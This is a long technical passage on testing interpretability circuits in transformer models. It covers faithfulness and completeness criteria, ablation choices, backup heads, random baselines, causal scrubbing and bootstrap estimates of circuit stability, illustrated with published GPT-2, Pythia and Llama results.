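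*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) later trained models by the same convention, with three seeds at each level of sparsity, to measure how sparsity affects claims about circuits. Pruning, which removes weights from a finished model, seems less useful. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits in a dense vision transformer contained 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units, and circuits in the pruned versions contained 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. In a larger model, the pruned circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights, but they took up a larger share of the weights that remained. A circuit can therefore have fewer connections because researchers removed weights, even if its computation is no simpler.

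### Whether a better score means a better circuit

A search is limited by the score it optimizes. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by its KL divergence from the full network on 100 prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network on 100 other prompts (or, for the year task, a valid answer). In both tests, they replaced the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts.

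Across four tasks in pretrained language models, faithfulness often favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts:

| Search method | Pairs ranked the wrong way | Average loss from the wrong choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 1.96 |

The losses are small. On 100 prompts, a measured agreement of 98% with the network has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so some of these reversals are probably noise. The results were much worse when Geng and colleagues scored circuits with zeros in place of the missing signals. Among edited versions of the published circuit for the year task, the wrong circuit got the better score in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

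They attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the parts inside the circuit. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were also ranked wrongly on the second set of prompts, and restored the full network's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one choice of connections corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They tried up to 50 random choices per pair, which made success more likely, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

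Geng and colleagues also ablated the rest of the network when they measured which circuit was better, so this measure has the same limitation as the faithfulness score. A circuit that agrees with the network more often may still compute the answer differently. The study therefore shows that faithfulness can fail even at selecting the circuit that best matches the network's behaviour, which is easier than recovering its mechanism. The same-gender prompts gave a more informative test because they separated two candidate algorithms. An analyst with several circuits from a search can compare them on prompts of this kind that the search did not use, and should be wary of choosing between them by a small difference in the search score.

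## Checking that the circuit accounts for the behaviour

A search picks the circuit with the best score, so the circuit needs further tests that the search did not use. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) and applied them to their 26-head circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Their account of "John and Mary went to the park. John gave a ball to" goes like this:

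| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that mark and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Send a similar signal by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
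| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The tests below leave the MLP layers running. Those layers matter, because ablating all of them after the first changes the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains what the heads do, given working MLP layers.

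### The three criteria

F(M) is the full network's average logit difference, and F(C) is that average when every head outside the circuit C is ablated. K is a set of heads from the circuit, and v is a single head.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every K.
- **Minimality:** for every v, |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| should be large for at least one K.

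The full network's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 3.10 / 3.56 = 87% of it. Mueller and colleagues' formula for faithfulness also subtracts the score of a fully ablated network from both values before dividing, which makes little difference if that score is near zero.

The two previous-token heads illustrate the minimality test. The circuit scores 2.28 with one of them removed and 1.31 with both removed, so the second head's minimality score is 0.97, or 27% of 3.56. Every head in the circuit reached at least 1%, but that is a low threshold. Two of the backup heads barely met it, changing the score only from 0.45 to 0.41 after other heads had been removed.

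Completeness is the hardest criterion to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the network responded similarly. They then built subsets by repeatedly adding the head that most increased the mismatch. Some of these subsets gave mismatches of up to 3.09, so the circuit failed the test. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, which makes it hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

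### How errors cancel

A circuit can score near 100% because it leaves out helpful and harmful parts in about equal measure. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which had no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit's score was within 0.1 of the full network's, closer than the larger circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would prefer it. But when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the network and the simpler circuit, the network did much better, which showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Removing both negative name movers from the 26-head circuit raises its score to 4.07, well above the full network's.

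Errors can also cancel across prompts. Suppose the network's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other. The averages match, but the circuit is off by 3 on both prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that scores for the indirect-object circuit also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the network's logit difference was close to zero. An average score should therefore come with the typical error on a single prompt, which is 3 in the two-prompt example.

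A faithfulness score far above 100% is also a failure. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 348%. As the researchers lowered the threshold to include more features, faithfulness slowly approached 100%, which suggests that the small circuit had left out features that suppress the answer.

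### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

All of these scores depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". On a "Mary" prompt, the three usual replacements are:

| Ablation | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the signal and the constant 5 that later parts may rely on |
| Mean | 5 | Removes the signal and keeps the constant |
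| Resampled from a "John" prompt | 4 | Keeps the constant and inserts a signal for the other answer |

The mean also depends on which prompts go into it. Every indirect-object prompt repeats a name, so averaging over such prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three different names. A mean can also be a value that a head never produces. For example, a head that writes only +1 or −1, equally often, has a mean of 0. Resampling avoids this problem for a single part, but not always for several parts together.

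Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested three circuits with different ablation methods: the indirect-object circuit, one that fills in the next argument name in Python documentation (the docstring circuit), and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

| Circuit | Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
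| Indirect object | Ablate connections instead of heads | Median rises well above 100%, against a published average of 87% |
| Indirect object | Resample instead of using the mean | Scores fall, clearly so when ablating heads |
| Docstring | Keep heads and connections only at the stated token positions | Scores fall sharply |
| Docstring | Ablate connections with the mean instead of resampling | Scores rise sharply |
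| Sport | Resample instead of using the mean | Accuracy falls to 0% |

The last result is weaker evidence against the circuit than it seems. Under mean ablation, a fully ablated network still gets about 33% right, which is chance with three sports to choose from. Under resampling, it gets 0%, because the inserted activations come from an athlete in a different sport. Also, the researchers who found this circuit were only trying to locate where the network recalls the fact.

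The indirect-object circuit has a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads outside it. This left every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including those left out of their account. The published 87% is therefore for a larger circuit than the one they described.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. In the compiled Tracr network that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x", one connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. This helps explain why ACDC, run with corrupted activations, had seemed to do poorly on two Tracr networks. Its results were compared with reference circuits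 that were correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to match resampling, ACDC and adapted versions of two other search methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

They advise matching the test to the claim by ablating connections if the claim is about connections, and distinguishing token positions if it is about specific positions. For the replacement value, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only choose which name. Using an average over ordinary web text would probably also remove the decision to output a name, with less disruption than zeros.

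### Redundancy and backup heads

Ablating parts one at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose a network outputs max(A, B), where A and B are normally 1 and ablation sets them to 0. Ablating either part leaves the output at 1, so neither appears to matter, but ablating both gives 0. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since the output is still 1 when B is ablated, yet the behaviour also survives without A. If the network instead outputs min(A, B), ablating A destroys the behaviour, but A can't produce it alone. A circuit should therefore preserve the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour.

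The redundancy in GPT-2 small is more complicated. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They traced the direct effects again and found that other heads had taken over. Of the eight they labelled backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to increase it.

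In the max example, B's output is 1 whether or not A is present, whereas a backup head changes its output once the name movers are ablated. We can tell these cases apart by recording B's output before and after ablating A. Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, try to separate redundant connections from the rest automatically. They describe the connections into a part as an AND gate (all are needed), an OR gate (any one is enough) or an ADDER gate (their effects add up). They run the same search twice, once corrupting the clean run and once restoring the corrupted run, and keep about the same number of connections each time. They label a connection AND if only the corrupting search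 finds it, OR if only the restoring search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

Researchers checked the gate labels (AND, OR or ADDER) on the indirect-object task by removing one or two connections into the same part of the circuit. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several name movers, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

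Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, but removing them from the network did more damage. The extra damage would be expected if the ordinary search had missed some backups, which faithfulness alone could not have shown. The labels are less reliable. If one search keeps more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that heads with quite different roles produced the same pattern in the two directions, which is another reason for caution.

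### Comparing with random circuits

Even a poor circuit may beat an empty one, so it is fairer to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison and four others into statistical tests. They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits found in trained models: induction, indirect object, docstring, and "greater than" (the year task).

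| Test | Null hypothesis | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40% to 60% of prompts | Count how often each does better | Only the Tracr circuits pass |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Permutation test across prompts | Tracr and induction pass |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant ones | Add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing their connections | Tracr, induction and docstring pass |
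| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Compare with 100 random circuits | All four trained circuits pass at equal size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Remove 100 random circuits of the same size | All four pass against circuits from outside their own connections; docstring fails against circuits from the whole network |

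In the first three tests, a circuit passes unless the data reject the null hypothesis. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each error. A circuit that is too high by 3 on half the prompts and too low by 3 on the rest would pass, while one that is always too low by 0.001 would fail.

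The last two tests require rejecting the null hypothesis. At the 5% level, a circuit must beat at least 96 of 100 random ones. A circuit that beats 90% of random circuits in the long run has a 2.4% chance of beating at least 96 out of 100, but a 5.8% chance of beating at least 95, which is above the 5% level. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits even when the random ones had 90% of the model's connections. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will usually cut some connections that the task needs.

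Shi and colleagues found that neither circuit was minimal. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit had passed its original minimality test, but that test covered attention heads rather than connections, and a head passed if it mattered once some chosen set of other heads had been removed.

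Random comparisons are also useful for checking that removing a circuit does specific damage. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, with some passages that state a codeword and later ask for it. To find candidate heads, Xu measured how many directions each head's output varied in across prompts. If the outputs' singular values are σ₁, σ₂, …, and pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, the participation ratio is

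exp(−the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is 1 if every output lies along one direction, and 10 if the outputs vary equally along ten. In four first-layer heads it rose from about 2 to over 20 as the model learned the task. Xu then set heads' outputs to zero in the fully trained model:

| Heads removed | Codeword accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four candidates | 0.151 | 1.823 |
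| Four others in the same layer | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| The most important candidate alone | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All 16 in the layer | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four candidate heads together lowers accuracy on the codeword task by 0.69, although a figure caption in the paper gives the fall as about 0.96 to 0.20. The null hypothesis is that removing any four heads from this layer would do as much harm. The control makes that implausible, since it damaged ordinary text prediction almost as much as removing the candidates did, without affecting the codeword task. The candidates are also partly redundant, because the drops in accuracy from removing them one at a time add up to only 0.37.

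Xu reports only two control sets from this layer, the matched set and one other random set, and two controls can't give a p-value below 1/3. The 12 other heads form 495 possible sets of four, so testing 19 of them would be easy and could bring p down to 0.05. Removing control heads can also lower accuracy. In a 124-million-parameter model, removing six candidate heads cut accuracy on an induction task from 16.1% to 0.85%, but removing matched random heads cut it to 10.6%. Over a third of the fall could therefore reflect general damage.

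### Looking for the worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from its network. They paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the two outputs for all million pairs. They also ran a gentler version, in which each pair matched in everything except what the original researchers had varied, such as the names.

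| Circuit | Any pair: average | Any pair: maximum | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit performed best. Even in its ten worst cases among the unrestricted pairs, its top answer matched the network's. The indirect-object circuit failed on ordinary sentences. After "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the network predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". The corrupted prompt in that pair had three different names, so "them" would have been a natural continuation. The resampled activations probably introduced that answer, but the failure still counts against the claim that everything outside the circuit is unimportant.

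uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit become active when the sentence mentions a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The evidence is thin. Their data has only eight objects, and among the ten worst pairs "basketball" appears as often as "kiss". Five of those ten also share a single corrupted prompt.

The maximum divergence found depends on how many prompts the analyst tries, so it helps to set a limit in advance. The analyst can then test the null hypothesis that at least 1% of prompts exceed the limit. If 299 independent prompts all stay within it, the analyst can reject that hypothesis at the 5% level, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. By the formula in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 1,049 prompts with no more than five failures support the same conclusion. The million pairs above reuse the same prompts, so they count as closer to 1,000 independent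 samples.

### Testing the explanation as well as the parts

The tests so far check whether the right parts are in the circuit, but not whether the account of what each part does is correct. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tests both at once. The null hypothesis is that the behaviour stays the same when activations that are equivalent under the explanation are swapped.

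Suppose the claim is that part A records whether the first of two numbers is even, part B does the same for the second, and the network outputs True if the two records match. For the input (4, 7), the answer is False. The analyst would:

1. Replace A's activation with one from a random input whose first number is even, such as (10, 2).
2. Replace B's with one from a random input whose second number is odd, such as (6, 3).
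3. Replace everything outside the circuit with activations from unrelated inputs.
4. Check that the output is still False, and repeat for many inputs.

If A's activation also carries the number's size, and the network uses that information, some of these swaps will change the output. The full method gives every path through the network its own copy of each part, so that different paths can receive different swaps. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and Miller and colleagues say this often makes the method impractical.

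Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes using the method to refine explanations of how a small language model performs induction and how a network checks whether parentheses balance.

Vague or overcautious explanations can pass too easily. If the analyst claims that A records the exact number, but the network uses only whether it is even, the test allows fewer swaps, and all of them will succeed. At the extreme, the claim that every detail matters allows no swaps, so it can't fail. It therefore helps to add swaps that should change the answer, as in distributed alignment search. For example, replacing A's activation with one from an input whose first number is odd should turn False into True.

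An explanation can also be tested without ablation, by using it to predict when the whole network will fail. The indirect-object circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence named John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so an extra mention of just any name does not cause the errors. The researchers point out that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the prediction was specific and could have been wrong.

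### An order for the checks

1. **Choose the ablation to fit the claim, and ablate everything outside the circuit.** Reject the circuit if the behaviour disappears, or if the average score looks good but the typical error on one prompt is a large share of the network's logit difference.
2. **Ablate only the circuit.** Reject the claim that the circuit is complete if much of the behaviour survives.
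3. **Repeat both steps with at least 19 random circuits of the same size, from the same layers.** Reject the circuit if any of the 19 does as well. Apply the same rule to the search method if it also finds a circuit for a nonsense task.
4. **Remove the same subsets from the circuit and from the full network, including whole groups of similar heads.** Reject completeness if the two scores separate.
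5. **Remove each part alone and together with its likely backups.** Drop any part that never matters more than a randomly added one.
6. **Read the worst prompts from a fresh sample.** Reject the circuit for any type of prompt on which it regularly gives a different answer from the network.
7. **Make swaps that should preserve the answer, swaps that should change it, and prompts that should make the full network fail.** Reject the explanation if these predictions do no better than a matched control, even if the list of parts has passed every other check.

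## Measuring how much the circuit changes with data, settings and training run

All of these checks start from one circuit, found by one search on one set of prompts in one trained network. With different prompts, the same search might have selected other connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of how much it would change if someone repeated the work.

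### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

The bootstrap imitates collecting new data by drawing from the data already at hand:

1. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Run the whole search again, including any choice of threshold.
3. Repeat at least 100 times.
4. Report how often each connection appears, and how far the circuits overlap.

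The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose three runs give these circuits:

| Run | Connections |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, c, e |
| 3 | a, b, d, f |

Runs 1 and 2 share three of the five connections found in either run, an overlap of 0.6. Runs 1 and 3 also overlap by 0.6, and runs 2 and 3 share two of six connections, an overlap of 0.33, so the average overlap is 0.51. Connections a and b appear in every run, c and d in 67% of runs, and e and f in 33%. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) calls a connection stable if it appears in over 90% of runs and unstable if it appears in under 50%.

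Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.6 have 75% of their connections in common, so the overlap can make them seem less similar than they are. A difference in size also lowers the overlap. If a circuit of 50 connections lies entirely inside one of 100, the overlap is only 0.5. Containment, the share of the smaller circuit that also appears in the larger one, is 1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both measures for circuits from different seeds. On the indirect-object task, the median overlap was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93, so the smaller circuits were mostly contained in the larger ones.

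Larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of the network's connections overlap by about p / (2 − p), which is 0.18 for p = 0.3 and 0.005 for p = 0.01. Error bars also need care, because the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 circuits come from only 100 runs and so aren't independent.

The analyst can then build a circuit from the connections that appear in most runs, but it has to go through the earlier checks again because it may not match the circuit from any single run. Keeping only the connections that appear in every run is risky. If either of two backup connections is enough, the search may keep one in some runs and the other in the rest, and this rule would then drop both.

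### What to repeat for which claim

| Claim | What to repeat | Unit of replication |
|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts would give the same circuit | The search, on resampled prompts | Prompt, or family of near-copies |
| The network uses this circuit however the task is worded | The search, on other templates | Template |
| The result doesn't depend on the search | The search, with other scores, ablations and thresholds | Search setting |
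| Networks trained this way develop this circuit | Training, then the search | Training run |

A thousand resamples from one network provide information only about that network. Finding a circuit in all three of three training runs is also weak evidence about training in general, because a circuit that only 37% of runs develop would appear in all three about 5% of the time. If the circuit appears in all six of six runs, we can rule out, at the same 5% level, only that fewer than 61% of runs develop it. Comparing training runs also requires matching parts by what they do, because the heads in a layer have no fixed order. Head 3 in one network may have the same function as head 7 in another.

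Search settings aren't a random sample, so it makes more sense to report the range of results than a p-value. *CIRCUS* (2026) ran a search with 25 combinations of settings. Only 2.5% of the connections appeared in all 25 circuits, and 73% appeared in fewer than half. The correlation between how often a connection appeared and the effect of ablating it was 0.29, so a connection that appears often isn't necessarily important.

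### How large the variation is

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard ran gradient-based searches for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement and the year task. They repeated the searches on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets and, for every task except agreement, on paraphrased prompts. In the table, error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

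| Search repeated on | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap datasets | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

They conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling than to changes in prompt content. But the bootstrap is meant to estimate the variation between new datasets, so the first two rows should be similar. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with new ones. Something other than the resampling probably differed between the experiments, which makes the rows hard to compare.

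Many of the circuits also reproduced the network's behaviour poorly. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with the network on at least 74% of prompts. Instability among such circuits is weak evidence about circuits that have passed the earlier checks. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small are more informative, with an error of 0.11. Their overlap under the bootstrap was 0.67, so a typical pair shared about 80% of their connections.

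Much of the variation arises when the search uses scores to decide whether to keep each connection. Méloux and colleagues found that a connection's score typically varied between prompts by about half its average with exact patching, and often by more than its average with a gradient estimate. Suppose only one of two connections can be included in a circuit, their true average scores are 1.00 and 0.95, and each score varies between prompts by as much as its average. With 100 prompts, each estimated average is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.1, but the weaker connection still scores higher about 36% of the time, which changes the circuit.

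Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers changed the ablation and the way the search combined scores. The two resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections but shared only three of the 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the network on about 20% of prompts, so we can't choose between them by error rate.

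They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap runs is above 0.8. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.8 means they share 89% of their connections.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced integrated gradients with a score called conductance. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the activation's change at each step and adds up the results, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the total change. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 2 in the second, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 2 × 2 = 4. Conductance gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, which is correct because the activation moved only when it had no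 effect. Across GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much with conductance as with integrated gradients, and often more.

Circuits still vary between templates even with a better score. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging the scores over all the prompts would produce a circuit that mixes the two groups and might not describe either one.

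### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for some kinds of stability. Its procedure deletes each prompt with probability q, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a connection if the true share of runs that would select it is above a threshold τ, and excludes it if the share is below 1 − τ. It abstains if the share is in between, or if 1,000 runs aren't enough to tell.

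The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r prompts. A run can change only if it keeps at least one of them, and it deletes all of them with probability qʳ. A connection's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − qʳ. If the share starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as

τ − (1 − qʳ) ≥ 1/2, or r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln q

With τ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the limit is 9.96, so stability is guaranteed for up to nine changes. Anani and colleagues used these values for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For image networks, they usually guaranteed it for only one.

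The paper states that the certified circuit stays the same after these changes, but the proof shows only that each certified connection keeps its majority. A connection's share could fall from 92% to 60%, and the procedure would then abstain from including it.

The largest guarantees, for 42 to 59 changes, come from randomly deleting each prompt in a 100-prompt dataset with 99% probability. About 37% of runs would have no prompts left, so no connection could receive 90% of the votes unless the search selected it even when given an empty dataset. These guarantees therefore depend on how the software handles empty datasets.

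The computing time depends on the search method. For an image network, Anani and colleagues calculated each input's scores once and reused them, so 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single run and 1,007 seconds for 1,000 runs without reuse. ACDC can't reuse scores because each removal affects the next measurement. In a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. At that rate, certifying one circuit with 1,000 runs would take nearly 10,000 GPU-hours.

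The guarantee covers changes to the dataset, but not to the search settings or the training run. The paper's results on stability across random seeds come from repeating the deletions on the same network. A certified circuit can still be too large to understand. On the indirect-object task, the best one kept 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections, or about 4,200.

### Whether there is one circuit to find

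Even a perfectly stable circuit might not be the only one that works. Given enough data, a search with no random choices returns the same circuit every time, even if many others would work equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that got every answer right. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations.

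XOR can have many readings because different formulas give the same answers:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. In principle, swapping activations could tell two such algorithms apart. But when the researchers tested two candidate algorithms this way, both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's activations.

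The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. It fell when a network was trained on several logic gates at once.

These counts overstate the problem somewhat. A working circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as another circuit, and the researchers didn't require that removing a circuit break the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. Still, more than one explanation remained even when the researchers chose the smallest circuit. This may not matter for predicting or controlling the network, as Méloux and colleagues point out, but it does matter to someone who claims that the network computes "A or B" first.

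### Unreliable searches or too fine a description

Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in five Pythia language models. Each prompt contained five words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each band and for the control.

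| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On average, circuits for different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits for the same band, and they worked nearly as well on each other's prompts as on their own. One exception was in the largest model, where circuits found with the more common words got only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right, while circuits found with rarer words got 92.1% of prompts with common words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

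The falling overlap doesn't show that circuits in larger models are less stable, because the overlap expected by chance also falls. Circuits in the smallest model kept about 31% of its connections, so two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.18. Circuits in the largest model kept 2.8%, which reduces the chance overlap to 0.014.

These results could mean that the search is unreliable, because it selects different connections each time, or that a list of connections is too detailed a description, because many lists describe the same mechanism. Four kinds of evidence help to decide which.

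If using more prompts or a better score makes the circuits agree, their differences were at least partly noise. Scoring with conductance improved agreement, and *Seeing Through Circuits* found that stability rose steadily with dataset size.

Testing each circuit on the other's prompts can reveal a real difference in mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), two circuits for differently worded versions of a task overlapped by 0.46, more than the circuits in Pythia-1.4B. But one had a faithfulness of only 39% on the other version, compared with 93% for that version's own circuit. The shortfall in the opposite direction was 12 points. Both shortfalls were larger than resampling noise would explain, so ranking these two cases by overlap alone would have put them in the wrong order.

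Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect such a difference. They trained ten small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke only the copying rule, and ablating the MLP layers there broke only the recall rule. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also worked on each other's prompts, but the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a switch between attention heads and MLP layers, but they might miss a subtler difference.

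Ablating the connections unique to each of two circuits can reveal redundancy. If the full network can still do the task with only one set ablated, whichever set it is, but fails when both are ablated, it has two routes, and each search found one. If it can still do the task with both sets ablated, those connections were probably noise. The Pythia study didn't include this test, so its results don't show whether the models have several routes.

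If a list of connections is too detailed, a coarser description should make predictions that hold for all the circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the answer had connections that appeared in the circuits for every band, which fits the standard account of induction. But a coarser description is also easier to satisfy. The connections common to all bands gave an accuracy of only about 0.12 on their own. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same parts raised accuracy to about 0.97, mostly through connections outside that common set.

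## Working out what each part computes

A tested circuit shows which parts matter and how they connect. To turn it into an algorithm, we also need to know what quantity each part reads, what it does with that quantity, and what it passes on. Working backwards from the output usually helps, because the last parts write to the logits, and each logit stands for a known token.

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) worked out what each part of a small transformer computes. Its encoder reads the prompt and its decoder writes the answer. Each prompt defines a made-up code, for example that A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The function S therefore outputs the colour of the third token, then the first, then the third again, so the network should answer "A S B" with blue, red, blue. The network got 94% of new prompts right.

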